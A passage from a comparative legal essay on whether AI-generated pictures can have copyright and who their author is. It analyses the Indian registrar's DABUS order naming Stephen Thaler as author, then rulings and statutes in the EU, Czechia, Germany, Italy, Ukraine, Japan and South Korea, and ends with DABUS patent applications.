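Thaler and Hariharan replied that section 2(d)(vi) would have almost nothing to apply to if every work needed a human being's choices in its final expression. This argument is weaker in India than in Britain, because the Indian Act does not limit computer-generated works to those without a human author. Pandit could have required some human creativity, and the clause would still have applied to works shaped by both a person and a computer.

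The finding also rests on limited evidence. Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India*, an Indian law firm's analysis, points out that a lack of evidence of copying does not prove independent creation. Pandit had Thaler's description of the system and no opponent with a reason to challenge it.

### How Thaler became the author against his will

Section 2(d) lists an author for each kind of work: the composer of music, the person who takes a photograph, the producer of a film. Pandit treated the list as attribution rules, reasoning that Parliament had chosen one person for each so that officials would not have to trace everyone's contribution.

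Thaler argued that the word "causes" requires that kind of tracing. He said he was only the "upstream" cause of the picture, because he had built and trained the system, and that DABUS was the "immediate and operative" cause. Pandit replied that the clause contains no such categories, and that the device that generates a work can be different from the person who causes it to exist.

To illustrate this, Pandit described how researchers, editors, typists and printers help to produce a book without becoming its authors. The comparison is poor because a printer reproduces words that somebody else chose, whereas DABUS, on the account Pandit accepted, determined how the tunnel and the flowers looked. DABUS's nearest counterpart in publishing is a ghostwriter, whom copyright law would ordinarily treat as the author. The wording of the clause is a better argument, because Parliament wrote "person",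 and to cause something to be created can mean getting it made by other means.

Pandit then pointed to Thaler's own account of how he had designed and configured the system, supplied its pictures and words, and started the process. Thaler had pleaded most of these facts to explain why he was not the author. No other person had done any of this. Under the order, owning or developing a system does not make someone the author of everything it produces, because the person's acts must be sufficiently connected to the particular work. Thaler's acts met that test, so Pandit treated him as the author.

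### Autonomy, conception and the "mastermind"

Thaler mainly argued that DABUS had worked alone. Pandit accepted this but wrote that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work". Execution covers the steps DABUS carried out after Thaler started it, while conception, as Pandit used the word, covers the decisions that led to those steps. DABUS did not design its own architecture, choose its training method, supply its inputs or decide that the picture should be created and published.

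The distinction is a good argument against the claim that DABUS was the author. It is less convincing as a reason for naming Thaler, because someone who conceives a painting usually has at least a rough idea of what will be in it. By his own account, Thaler conceived a machine and learned what the picture looked like only after it was finished.

Pandit relied on American cases that Hariharan had cited. In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), a consultant who had contributed substantially to the Islamic elements of the film *Malcolm X* claimed to be one of its authors. The federal appeals court rejected his claim because an author is the "master mind" to whom a work owes its origin. That phrase comes from *Burrow-Giles*, the 1884 case about the photograph of Oscar Wilde. The U.S. Copyright Office had cited *Burrow-Giles* when it refused Thaler's application, and Pandit used the same case to find that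 Thaler was the author of the picture.

Nanda and Subramanian object that the American cases depend on creative control over the expression, and that Pandit treats the person who initiated the process as its mastermind. They are right about the cases. A passage Pandit quoted describes the photographer as the one who "actually formed the picture by putting the persons in position", and Thaler did not position anything.

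Pandit anticipated part of this criticism and wrote that the American cases were only "descriptive aids" and that the result depended on the Indian statute alone. This protects the result but leaves the test uncertain. Pandit asks in one paragraph who initiated the work, but in another requires the author to have exercised "creative control" and made "proximate and material arrangements". The second phrase is close to the British wording that India's Parliament did not adopt.

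Maya's claim to her lighthouse picture could depend on which paragraph of the decision a later official follows. She decided to have the picture made and started the generator, so she would qualify as its initiator. If the official requires creative control, her seven-word prompt may not be enough, as it would not be in the United States. The generator's developer did more of what Pandit credited to Thaler, since it designed, configured and trained the system, but it had no connection with this picture. An official might find the picture original and still struggle to name its author.

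Goel, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for legal practitioners, consider it undecided whether prompting is enough for copyright. Patel (2026), in *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users*, thinks people who control the inputs and the creative process could get copyright, but is less certain about those who only prompt, select or edit. Mishra (2026), in *Who owns the machine's imagination?*, doubts that a generic prompt such as "draw a landscape" would be enough.

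### Why a film company and a Hindu idol are not precedents

Even if DABUS had caused the work to be created, it would also have had to be a "person" to count as the author. Thaler pointed out that Indian law already accepts authors who are not human, since a film's author is its producer, which can be a company. A word should normally have the same meaning throughout a statute, so he argued that "person" in the clause on computer-generated works could include DABUS.

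Pandit agreed with the rule of interpretation but used it against him. Throughout the Act, "person" means someone the law already recognises, who can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A production company has these capacities before it makes a film. Under the clauses on films and computer-generated works, the author must already be a person, so neither clause can turn something into one.

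Pandit added that a producer earns authorship by conceiving the project, raising the money, hiring the people and seeing the film through to distribution. Thaler is the person who most resembles a producer in the making of the tunnel picture.

On Pandit's reading, a company could presumably be the author of a computer-generated picture, just as a human being could, because a company is legally a person. A company could also be the author in Britain.

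The comparison with idols came from the same line of argument. In Indian law, a Hindu idol is a juristic person, and a human representative called a shebait manages its property and acts for it. The argument was that a person could perhaps act for DABUS in the same way. Thaler's side had dropped this argument by the end of the hearings, but Pandit answered it anyway.

An entity must already be a legal person before anyone can represent it. A guardian can sue for a child because the child is already a person with rights. Directors act for a company the law has already created, and a shebait acts for an idol Indian law has already recognised. In each case, the representative exercises rights that already exist. If representation could also create rights, anyone could turn a car into a legal person by offering to speak for it. Accepting DABUS on this basis would, in Pandit's words, create "a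 new class of technological juristic persons" by administrative interpretation. The order leaves that choice to Parliament.

The argument soundly explains why a registrar cannot make DABUS a person, but it gives no reason why the law should not. Judges largely gave Indian idols their legal status, so Parliament is not the only body that has extended legal personality in India. DABUS lacks the recognition that an idol has, and Pandit did not say that it fails because it lacks a mind.

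It is also uncertain how much of the ruling depends on personhood. Pandit at one point called the question "academic", because DABUS had not caused the work in the relevant sense. Yet the order's closing summary states that DABUS cannot be the author because it lacks legal personality. Either ground alone would defeat the machine's claim, so a court could reject DABUS without discussing companies and idols.

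### A missing link in the chain of title

Thaler's claim to ownership had a separate defect. In India the author is the first owner of the copyright, with exceptions for employers and for some commissioned works. Anyone else needs a written transfer signed by the owner. If DABUS was the author, Thaler could own the copyright only through an exception or a transfer from DABUS, and he accepted that DABUS could not hold or transfer anything.

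He argued that no transfer was necessary because he had built and owned the system, the picture was made at his request, and nobody else claimed it. He compared himself to someone who commissions a work. Pandit found that no exception applied, and that owning a machine does not by itself confer copyright in everything it produces. The lack of a rival claim did not help him, because the Register must still be legally correct. People consult the Register to learn who can permit them to reproduce a picture, and if it listed an author who could never have passed on the rights, they would not know whom to ask.

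None of this would matter if Thaler were the author, since he would then ordinarily be the first owner and need no transfer. At the hearing on 24 June, Pandit offered him the chance to amend the form to name himself as the author, and he declined. His lawyers proposed instead that the Register name Thaler as the author if it also recorded that DABUS had generated the work.

Abbott (2026), who represents Thaler, gives a milder account of this exchange in *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works*. He says that his side proposed naming Thaler while explaining that the work was AI-generated, and that the application failed on a "separate procedural issue". Pandit regarded the proposal as conditional, because Thaler would accept authorship only if DABUS received official recognition, and nobody had filed a corrected form. Both descriptions fit the same offer, but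 "procedural" understates the outcome, since Pandit had rejected on its merits the claim that DABUS was the author, and Thaler had maintained that claim to the end.

The order does not settle whether the Register may mention DABUS merely as the system that generated the picture. Pandit declined to use the registration form's remarks column here. An entry there could not indirectly give a machine authorship, ownership or legal personality. Thaler may still separately request a neutral note about the technology, and Pandit expressly left open whether that request would succeed. The broader question of when applicants must disclose their use of AI might need a uniform policy or new forms.

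Nanda and Subramanian think such notes would be useful, and cite the U.S. Copyright Office, which requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial. In the United States, this disclosure identifies the part of a work that copyright does not cover. But in India, where copyright may cover that part too, a note would record how the work came about, which is what Thaler had said he wanted all along.

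### The same picture under two laws

Thaler used the same strategy in both countries, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *India Copyrght Office rules Thaler, not AI, can be author* (2026) observes, and he fared much better in India. Both applications failed, but the American refusal left the picture without copyright on the facts he had pleaded, while the Indian refusal included findings that the picture was original and that he was its author.

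The American and Indian authorities both accepted that DABUS had worked autonomously, and both held that it could not be an author. They differed over what follows when a machine determines the expression. American judges concluded that there was no human creation to which copyright could attach. Pandit gave the machine's role no legal effect. It did not make the picture unoriginal, prevent Thaler from being the author, or entitle DABUS to a mention in the remarks column.

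The two cases are close to a controlled comparison, though their records were not identical. In India Thaler described his photographs, word lists and captions in detail, and Pandit weighed them. In the United States he raised his own role too late for the judges to consider it. Some of the difference in outcome may therefore come from the evidence. An American official who knew about the photographs might have asked whether they were still visible in the picture, and perhaps registered those parts. But most of the difference comes from the attribution rule. Pandit held that Thaler did not need to select the picture's expressive elements, and nothing in the American statute would allow an official to say that of a human author.

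An Indian minister had hinted at this result in February 2024, telling the upper house of Parliament that existing law was "well-equipped" to protect AI-generated works and needed no new category of rights. Thaler cited the statement in support of DABUS. Pandit read it as supporting protection for the output, with a legal person as its author.

The Indian solution gives the legal author more than the British one, because India's Act neither shortens the term for computer-generated works nor excludes moral rights in them. As the author, Thaler would apparently hold copyright for his lifetime plus sixty years, and the right to be named on a picture he says he did not create. The order does not discuss whether that is appropriate. Before the ruling, Singhal had argued in *Can the Indian Copyright Act Accommodate Fully Autonomous AI Generated Output?* that the Act's core provisions are too human-centred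 to fit fully autonomous AI authorship. Naming Thaler avoids the practical difficulties of AI authorship, since he has a lifespan and can own things, but it gives a human creator's rights to someone who may not have created the expression.

### An administrative ruling under appeal

Pandit confined the ruling to the facts of this application and expressly declined to decide how the law applies to every form of AI-assisted creation. Pandit is an official, not a judge, and courts can depart from the order's reading of the Act.

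The refusal also leaves open whether Thaler has copyright in the picture, because copyright in India, as in the United States, does not depend on registration. Goel and colleagues describe registration as voluntary and as prima facie evidence, meaning that a court accepts the details on the Register unless someone disproves them. If Pandit's reading of the statute is correct, Thaler already has copyright in India and lacks only the certificate. He can apply again in his own name.

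Thaler appealed instead. *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*, by Thyagarajan, reports that on 26 November 2026 Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav asked for a response to the appeal and listed the next hearing for March 2027. This doesn't indicate the court's view of the merits. Thyagarajan describes the appeal as a challenge to the holding that an AI system cannot be an author, but in September Abbott had said that its purpose would be to have Thaler recognised as "the author and producer". If Abbott's description still holds, the court could rule for Thaler without deciding whether an AI system can be an author.

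The government may change the rule before the courts settle what it means. A committee on AI and copyright published its first working paper in December 2025. According to Rediff's *AI Copyright*, an official said the second would cover whether AI-generated content can have copyright and who its author is. The committee had promised that paper by February 2026, but in October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had not yet prepared it.

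## What have the European Union, Ukraine, Japan and South Korea chosen?

India's registrar named Stephen Thaler the author of a picture that he said a machine had created. By contrast, under a Ukrainian copyright law that took effect in 2023, a picture that a program generates by itself has an owner but no author. In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, such a picture generally has no copyright, although reports about individual cases in Japan and South Korea can give the opposite impression.

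### The European test

Each EU country has its own copyright law, but EU directives and the Court of Justice, the EU's top court, have harmonised much of it. Under the court's test of the author's "own intellectual creation", which British judges still apply, a work must reflect its author's personality through free and creative choices. It must also express those choices in a form that others can identify precisely. If technical constraints left the maker no room for choice, the result does not qualify as a work.

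The test does not mention machines. Lawyers infer from the words "personality" and "choices" that the author must be human. This is a natural reading, but the court developed the test to decide how creative a person's work had to be. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Copyright of AI-generated works* (2025) found that the EU has no specific rules on whether AI-generated works can have copyright, though the court's case law and national developments strongly suggest that human creativity is required.

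National governments are more definite. The Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire on the relationship between generative Artificial Intelligence and copyright* (2024) summarises written answers from 20 member states. They held that only a natural person can be an author, so purely AI-generated works cannot have copyright under the Berne Convention, although the treaty does not define "author". One government, evidently Ireland's, also reported that its law protects computer-generated works. The Irish rule resembles the British one and raises the same difficulty about originality.

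The European Parliament wants to keep AI-generated content unprotected, and its resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, asks for clarity that such content is in the public domain. The resolution is not binding, so whether content is protected still depends on national courts applying the general test.

### A Czech case about proof

Městský soud v Praze (2023), the Municipal Court in Prague, gave one of Europe's first rulings on an AI image. A man sued a law firm for using a picture of two hands on its website, asking the court to declare him the author and order the firm to remove it. He said he had asked an AI to show two parties signing a contract in a setting such as a Prague law office, with only their hands visible. The program's name is redacted in the published judgment, but IPKat (2024), an intellectual property blog, identifies it as OpenAI's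 DALL-E.

Judge Filip Liška told the plaintiff that he had to prove who had instructed the AI and with what words. The plaintiff lost because he had no evidence beyond his own statement. Only an author can sue for infringement, and he had not shown that he had written the prompt or that it had produced the picture.

Liška added, in a remark he said went beyond what the case required, that the picture was not a work because the man had not created it personally, and that the prompt was at most a theme or an idea. IPKat presents this remark as the holding, and the Council of the European Union summary describes a ruling in the same terms, but a remark of this kind carries less authority than a holding. The case mainly shows that someone who claims an AI image needs records to support the claim, as Feng and Zhou also learned in China. According to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law,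 nobody appealed, so no higher court has examined the remark.

Read literally, the remark would deny copyright to anyone who used an AI to generate a picture, however detailed their instructions. Later German rulings do not go that far. Liška ruled out the AI as the author in one sentence. Czech law requires an author to be a natural person, and he wrote that an AI "certainly" is not one. He did not discuss what the program could do or whether it had intentions.

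### Three logos in Munich

According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author?* (2026), a local court in Munich issued the first German ruling on whether a person who writes prompts is the author of the output. AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026) concerns three logos that a man had generated for his website and an acquaintance had copied. The two had argued beforehand about whether AI images have copyright. The court suspected that they were suing partly out of academic interest, but accepted that their dispute was also real.

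The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who, after every few blows, checks the stone against the statue he has in mind. The court agreed that a person can be the author of an AI image and can exert the necessary creative influence while prompting. But the creative elements in the prompts must dominate the output so strongly that the whole object counts as that person's original creation, and the claimant must prove that they do.

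None of the logos qualified:

- **The laptop with a floating law book** came from a two-line request for a simple but unusual logo.
- **The envelope in front of a columned building** came from a prompt of 1,700 characters, which the claimant had drafted and tested with care. It asked for something "modern, minimal, and distinctly original" and let the AI add colours that it thought would fit. The court compared this to a written commission for a human designer.
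- **The handshake with a bell** came from a short prompt, a choice among four results and a series of corrections. The court regarded the correction of the AI's mistakes as mere craft. Requests such as making the bell "look more artistic" left the artistic decision to the AI.

The court wrote that copyright does not reward investment, time or diligence, which rules out any argument based on the number of prompts. Its reasoning about the handshake logo is less convincing. The claimant had specified which hand should be darker and which should wear a suit sleeve, and those instructions fixed visible features of the logo. The court considered them minor changes to a design that the AI had already shaped. That may be right about this logo, but under the court's test such choices count only if they dominate the whole. In 2009 the Court of Justice accepted that even eleven words from a newspaper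 article might be protected if they expressed the author's own creation. It would be odd if people could hold copyright in a fragment of text they wrote but not in a feature they designed in a generated picture.

The judges in *Li v. Liu* also compared the prompter to a client, but their result depended on the AI having no will. The Munich court never asked whether the AI had a will. The claimant lost because he had behaved like a client, whatever the nature of the "designer". The only aspect of machine agency the court considered was autonomy, using a formula from German legal scholarship under which the model must be closer to an aid than to an independent instrument of creation.

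The court wrote that a fully software-driven output gets neither copyright nor a related right, a weaker protection for things such as recordings and performances. German law gives a related right even to an unoriginal photograph, usually for 50 years, so the court's remark would rule out the most obvious alternative for AI images. The remark was not necessary to the decision, because the claimant had sued only as an author.

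### A diving dog in Düsseldorf

A higher court soon faced the same issue from the opposite direction. *AI images in copyright law* (2026), from the German technology news site heise online, describes a dispute about a photograph of a dog diving for a toy. A former business partner of the photographer uploaded the photograph to an AI system and generated a new, almost comical picture of a diving dog. The photographer asked for an urgent order against it.

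The partner had a possible defence under the German rule on free adaptation, which allows new works inspired by older ones. On 2 April 2026 the Düsseldorf appeal court held that this defence applies only if the new picture is itself a work. So the partner needed to be the author of the AI image to defend himself, whereas Li and the man in Munich had claimed authorship in order to sue. The judges accepted that an AI user can be an author through very detailed settings, continuous and specific corrections, or deliberate creative selection among intermediate results. The defence failed because the partner did not explain which prompts or choices he had made.

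He still won, because the AI picture copied the idea of a dog reaching for a toy underwater, which anyone may use, but none of the photographer's creative choices about perspective, light or framing.

The Munich court held that choosing one of several results is not enough by itself. The Düsseldorf judges' list is slightly broader, because it allows for a selection that is itself creative. The two positions are consistent if choosing and developing images over many stages can be creative but picking a favourite from four logos is not.

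### Italy adds a word

Italy's parliament has written the human authorship requirement into statute. Under Article 25 of Law 132 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), copyright covers "human" works of the intellect, including those created with the help of AI tools if they result from the author's intellectual work. The law was published in Italy's official journal in September 2025 and took effect on 10 October.

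A fully autonomous output therefore has no copyright in Italy under this provision. For AI-assisted works, Apa and Marchisotti (2025), in *Italy enacts comprehensive AI law that establishes human authorship requirement*, expect courts to develop the standard case by case. The new wording does not specify whether 35 rounds of editing or 624 prompts would be enough for copyright.

A user who spent weeks on prompts might argue that this labour, which the Munich court ignored, counts as "intellectual work" under the Italian law. This argument would probably fail, because the EU's originality test also applies in Italy and depends on creative choices rather than effort. Italian legislators have mostly made explicit what European judges were already inferring. They did so by describing the author, and made no finding about what AI can or cannot do.

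### Ukraine's right without an author

Ukraine's copyright law, No. 2811-IX, came into force on 1 January 2023. Article 33 creates a right in "non-original objects" that a computer program generates. Lawyers call this right *sui generis* ("of its own kind") because it is separate from copyright. Its closest model is the EU's database right, which protects a maker's investment in collecting data even if nobody arranged the data creatively.

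An object qualifies if it differs from existing similar objects and the program generated it without the direct participation of a natural person. Ordinary copyright, not this article, covers works that people create with the help of computers. The right arises when the program generates the object and requires no registration.

Mondaq's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be An Author?* (2026) lists the possible holders of Ukraine's right in program-generated objects: the program's authors, their heirs, people who have acquired rights in the program, and its lawful users. They all qualify through their connection with the software, so none has to show that they shaped the output. The right lasts for 25 years from the start of the year after the program generated the object, whereas Ukrainian copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The holder can control copying and other commercial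 uses but has no moral rights, and nobody can demand credit as the author because the object has no author.

British law reaches a similar commercial result by naming a legal author. Ukraine's solution is more transparent, and it avoids the British puzzle about originality because its right does not require originality. The right still belongs to people and companies, not the program, and the law does not attribute any intention to the program. It assumes machine agency only in the sense that software can produce an object without direct human participation.

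Of the laws compared here, Ukraine's best fits Thaler's account of his picture. If DABUS generated a picture there today, Thaler could apparently own the right through his connection with the program, without claiming to be the picture's author. DABUS would not be credited as an author either.

The law does not make clear who would hold the rights to Maya's lighthouse picture. She may qualify as a lawful user of the image generator, but the article also lists the company that owns the program and does not rank the two. In practice the generator's terms of service would probably have to settle it. It is also unclear whether typing seven words counts as taking a "direct part" in forming the picture. If it does, the article does not cover her, and she must show that she is an author, which seven words may not support. A user who contributed only a little could end up with neither copyright nor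 this protection. Courts would have to draw the same line between human and machine contributions that troubles judges elsewhere, though here a picture that is clearly the machine's output still gets 25 years of protection.

Ukraine's right has had little visible effect so far. No prominent court ruling has tested it, and because it needs no registration, there is no official count of how many people rely on it in contracts. Its holders also cannot expect countries such as Germany or Japan to enforce it, because the Berne Convention protects the works of authors and the right covers output that has no author.

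Other European governments have shown little interest in copying Ukraine's right. The main findings of the Council of the European Union's summary state that member states agreed no such right was needed, though the detailed section attributes this view only to a majority. A few governments thought any protection for AI outputs should have a shorter term. Another suggested looking first at existing unfair competition rules, and one wanted to monitor the Ukrainian experiment. Most feared that such a right could weaken the position of human creators, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Its briefing describes the Ukrainian right as one for AI-generated images, but the article of Ukrainian law covers objects generated by computer programs in general, so a text or a tune could qualify.

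### Japan's guidance and 20,000 prompts

Japan's Copyright Act defines a work as a creative expression of thoughts or sentiments. In 1993, a government advisory committee concluded that, under this definition, a person who uses a computer as a tool can be an author if they have a creative intention and make a creative contribution. The Agency for Cultural Affairs' 2024 guidance, *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, keeps this approach for generative AI, but it does not bind courts.

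If a person gives an AI no instructions, or only simple ones, the output is not a work and nobody holds copyright in it, because it does not creatively express a person's thoughts or sentiments. The agency adds that an AI cannot be the author even when the output is a work, because an author is a person who creates a work and an AI has no legal personality. The agency relies more on legal capacity than Judge Millett did. But in the guidance it presents the AI's lack of legal personality as a fact about current law, and it gives no opinion on whether AI has feelings or intentions.

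For AI-assisted works, the agency discusses several factors:

| What the user did | How the Japanese guidance treats it |
|---|---|
| Wrote instructions | Detailed instructions that amount to creative expression count in the user's favour; long instructions that contain only ideas do not |
| Generated many versions | The number of attempts does not matter by itself, but checking each result and revising the instructions can |
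| Chose among the results | Choosing does not by itself make the user an author |
| Edited the output | The user has copyright in their creative additions, but editing does not extend it to the rest |

The Japanese agency's position is close to the American one, but the agency is more willing to accept that prompts can contain enough expression for copyright protection. It also notes that copying an unprotected output could still be an ordinary civil wrong if it damaged someone's business interests.

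In November 2025 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that police in Chiba, near Tokyo, were referring a 27-year-old man to prosecutors for allegedly copying another man's AI image without permission and using it on the cover of a book he sold. The other man had made the image with Stable Diffusion and told police that he had entered more than 20,000 prompts. Police evidently considered the image a work protected by copyright.

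Police had to treat the maker as a human author who had used AI as a tool, because otherwise there would have been no copyright to infringe. The case therefore does not mean that Japan protects AI-generated content as such, and a referral to prosecutors is not a court's finding. The figure of 20,000 would prove little, because the agency's guidance gives no weight to the number of attempts alone. The maker would have a stronger claim with evidence that he examined the results and changed his instructions to bring the picture closer to what he wanted.

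### South Korea registers a film made with AI

South Korea's Copyright Act leaves less to interpretation, because it defines a work as a creation that expresses *human* thoughts or emotions. The culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission applied this definition in a guide to generative AI in December 2023. Nobody owns copyright in an output to which no person has contributed creatively, and the commission will not register it. Someone who creatively modifies an output can register that contribution, and someone who creatively selects and arranges several outputs can register the result as a compilation. The ministry and the commission kept the same distinction in a separate registration guide in June 2025.

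The best-known example is *AI Suro's Wife*, a short film based on a Korean legend. The company Nara Knowledge Information used AI tools to make the images, voices and music, among other things. The commission registered the film at the end of 2023, and some news outlets ran headlines saying that an AI film had won copyright.

The registration is for a compilation, so it covers how people selected and ordered the generated material. Like the US registration of *Zarya of the Dawn* ten months earlier, it does not cover individual AI-generated images.

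Applicants in South Korea also have a reason to be honest about the AI's role, because obtaining a false copyright registration is a crime there. A Korean official would probably accept Thaler's reason for not naming himself as the author, but would still refuse to register the picture.

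## Do the differences show different attitudes to machine agency?

Officials in Seoul and New Delhi would both refuse to register a machine as the author of Thaler's tunnel picture. The Korean official would conclude that the picture has no author, while the Indian registrar has already concluded that its author is Thaler. None of the nine legal systems below accepts the machine as an author, and they differ mainly on whether a person involved is the author instead. "Fully autonomous" means that a person may have started the system but did not determine the expression.

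| Jurisdiction | Can the machine be the author? | Does the law protect a fully autonomous output? | Who holds the right? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Nobody, though people can own what they contributed | The Copyright Act's rules on authors presuppose a human being |
| Mexico | No | No | Nobody | The statute defines an author as a natural person, and authorship is a human right |
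| China | No | Probably not, though some courts protect images that a user shaped | The user, if the court finds enough intellectual input | A work needs a person's intellectual input, and AI is a tool without free will |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes, for 50 years, if it is original | Whoever made the necessary arrangements | Investors in computer output need encouragement |
| India | No | Yes, on the registrar's reading | The legal person who caused the work to be created | Parliament chose that person as the author |
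| European Union | No | No, except perhaps in Ireland | Nobody | Originality requires a person's free and creative choices |
| Ukraine | No | Yes, for 25 years, through a right separate from copyright | People or companies connected with the program | The special right does not need an author |
| Japan | No | No | Nobody | A work expresses a person's thoughts or sentiments |
| South Korea | No | No | Nobody | The statute defines a work as expressing human thoughts or emotions |

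The United Kingdom, India and Ukraine can protect a picture even if no person determined its expression. The other six systems require a human contribution, but their judges and officials differ over how much is enough. A Munich court asked whether the creative elements in the prompts dominated the result. The Beijing Internet Court found a set of prompts, a few settings and a choice among four pictures sufficient.

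In *Copyright Protection in the Age of Generative AI*, Bui (2026) sorts countries into an expansive group, including China, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan, and a traditional group, including the United States, the European Union and Vietnam. The grouping is a weak guide to attitudes because it does not fit the law well. Singapore's Court of Appeal requires a human author, and Japan's official guidance is close to the American position. Bui's criterion for the expansive approach is that a person selects data, sets parameters and steers the system towards a goal, so even this grouping is based on what people did.

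### The case that attitudes matter

Judges and officials often described machines in these cases, though they could have decided many of them without doing so. Justice Batres in Mexico wrote that AI lacks experience and feeling, and that even a conscious machine could not express feelings in a work. The Beijing judges relied on the premise that Stable Diffusion has no free will, since otherwise it would have resembled a hired painter. The Indian registrar looked for a "master mind" behind the picture and found Thaler. Batres was making a claim about human nature, the Beijing judges about tools, and the registrar about who was in charge. If countries held different views of machine agency, their reasons would probably differ in this way.

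A subtler version of the argument is that even the most technical rulings enforce an attitude to machine agency. Borthakur (2026), in *The Thaler Decision in India and the Crisis of Anthropocentric Patent Theory*, argues that judges in several countries have avoided the question of how the law should treat AI by presenting it as a narrow problem of statutory interpretation. They then interpret statutes whose drafters assumed that only people invent things. Similarly, in copyright, Congress assumed that authors were human when it gave rights to their widows and grandchildren, and Judge Millett applied that assumption in 2025.

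Borthakur's argument is good evidence of a shared assumption, but an assumption that legislators everywhere shared cannot explain why their laws differ. Different attitudes could explain this only if they varied with the outcomes, and they do not. Batres and the Beijing judges both denied that AI has a mind, yet García Báez got no rights in his avatar and Li won damages. The American judges and the Indian registrar both accepted that Thaler's system had worked autonomously, but only the registrar found that the picture had an author.

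Views about machines do seem to affect one kind of decision, which is whether a user contributed enough. The U.S. Copyright Office compares the generator to a hired painter, which makes the user look like a client, while the Beijing judges treat it as a tool, which makes the user look like the creator. These views of machine agency differ, though mainly in the modest sense of autonomy. They also partly concern particular software, which is why the Copyright Office limited its argument against Jason Allen to the technology of the time. A judge could move from one view to the other after seeing a program that follows instructions more closely, without changing any belief about minds or legal persons.

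### Laws older than the machines

Statutory wording explains the largest difference in the table. British and Indian law have attribution rules for computer-generated works, and American law has none.

These rules are poor evidence of present attitudes because most of them are old. British ministers were thinking of weather maps in 1987, and India's Parliament added its clause in 1994. Legislators in both countries had no experience of programs that make pictures on request. The judges and officials who now apply the clauses have to follow them whatever they think of AI. A country may keep an old rule by choice or because nobody has found the time to change it. The British government, for example, has left section 9(3) in place although it would prefer to drop it.

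Ukraine and Italy passed their laws much more recently, so their choices are more revealing. Ukraine chose to protect what a program generates by itself and Italy chose not to, but neither gave the program any rights. Both sets of rules are compatible with the view that software can produce a picture by itself. They differ over whether the people behind the software should have rights in the result.

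Statutory wording cannot explain every difference, because the Beijing and Zhangjiagang judges applied the same Chinese statute and the Zhangjiagang judges demanded more from the user. The wording may also reflect the attitudes of the legislators who chose it. In the UK, the surviving record of parliamentary debates suggests that legislators were guided more by a wish to protect investment than by any theory of what computers are.

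### Industrial policy and incentives

Wanting a large AI industry does not predict how generously a country protects AI outputs today. That motive is on record in the United Kingdom, where Lord Young wanted to give investors in computer systems confidence. But the United States attracts more AI investment than the United Kingdom and denies protection to AI-generated pictures. China has a national plan that calls for rules on AI outputs, yet its courts became stricter in 2025 and its top court declined to settle the question.

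India does not fit this explanation well. Borthakur cites a national AI strategy, the IndiaAI Mission and a draft data-governance framework as signs that the state sees AI as a source of growth, and finds it contradictory that Indian patent law recognises only human inventors. Such a contradiction would be expected if the officials who apply intellectual property statutes are not carrying out the government's industrial policy. In 2021, a parliamentary committee did recommend a separate category of rights for AI-related inventions, but when Thaler relied on its report, the Indian Patent Office (2026) replied that a recommendation does not change the statute.

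Courts and governments almost everywhere consider incentives for creators, but they reach opposite results depending on whose incentives they count. Millett observed that machines do not respond to economic incentives. The Beijing judges wanted to encourage people who use new tools. The British government thinks that copyright should encourage human creativity, and that cheap outputs no longer need a reward. These positions do not require different views of the machine, because everyone involved could agree with Millett's observation.

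### How high the decision-maker sits

Some of these "national" positions come from one court or one official, so they may not represent a settled national view. *Li v. Liu* is an unappealed judgment from the lowest level of the Chinese court system. A registrar issued the Indian copyright order, and the leading German copyright ruling on prompts comes from a local court. Mexico's position is better evidence of a settled view because it comes from the country's Supreme Court, although the judgment was made by four justices of a chamber that no longer exists.

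A decision-maker's rank also affects what they feel able to do. The Indian registrar left Parliament to decide whether DABUS should be a legal person. A supreme court might have more freedom, though the American and Mexican judges also deferred to legislators.

The rank of the deciding body does not explain the pattern by itself. Generous decisions have tended to come from lower-ranking bodies, as in Beijing and New Delhi, but the local court in Munich and the municipal court in Prague were strict. Rank matters mainly because a single low-level decision may not reflect the attitude of a whole country.

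### What the applicant claimed

Cases also differ because applicants make different claims about who made the work. In the United States, Thaler named a machine as the author and was refused registration, while Kent Keirsey named himself and registered his arrangement of AI-generated material. Their pictures were made differently, so this comparison is only suggestive. García Báez's case is closer to a test of whether the applicant's claim matters, because his photographs and instructions might have supported his own claim to authorship if he had not credited Leonardo.

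The applicant's account of how the output was made cannot explain why the American and Indian copyright decisions differ, since Thaler gave nearly the same account in both cases. But such an account can keep a court from reaching the question of human contribution. The litigation over DABUS as an inventor shows this much more clearly than the copyright cases do.

### The same machine as inventor

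A patent gives its holder a temporary monopoly over a new and non-obvious product or process, in exchange for publishing how it works. Thaler's patent applications are useful for comparing countries because the applicant, the machine and the claimed inventions were nearly the same everywhere. One invention is a food container whose wall has a fractal profile, with pits and bulges that let several containers lock together.

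If attitudes to machines explained the copyright results, countries that protect pictures AI generates autonomously should have been more willing to accept an AI inventor. The United Kingdom, India and New Zealand have rules on computer-generated works, but all three refused to accept an AI inventor, as did the United States, which has no such rule. South Africa was the only country with such a rule to grant Thaler a patent naming an AI as inventor.

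South Africa granted the patent on 28 July 2021, according to Adams & Adams' *South African Patent Office's Recent Grant of a Patent for an Invention* (2021), but the grant is weak evidence of a view about machines. Slaughter and May's *The edge of glory* explains that officials there check only the formalities. Because they do not check whether an invention is new, they are unlikely to have formed a view of what counts as inventing. The patent office had not given its reasons for the grant, according to The Conversation's *In a world first, South Africa grants a patent*.

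#### Two answers in Australia

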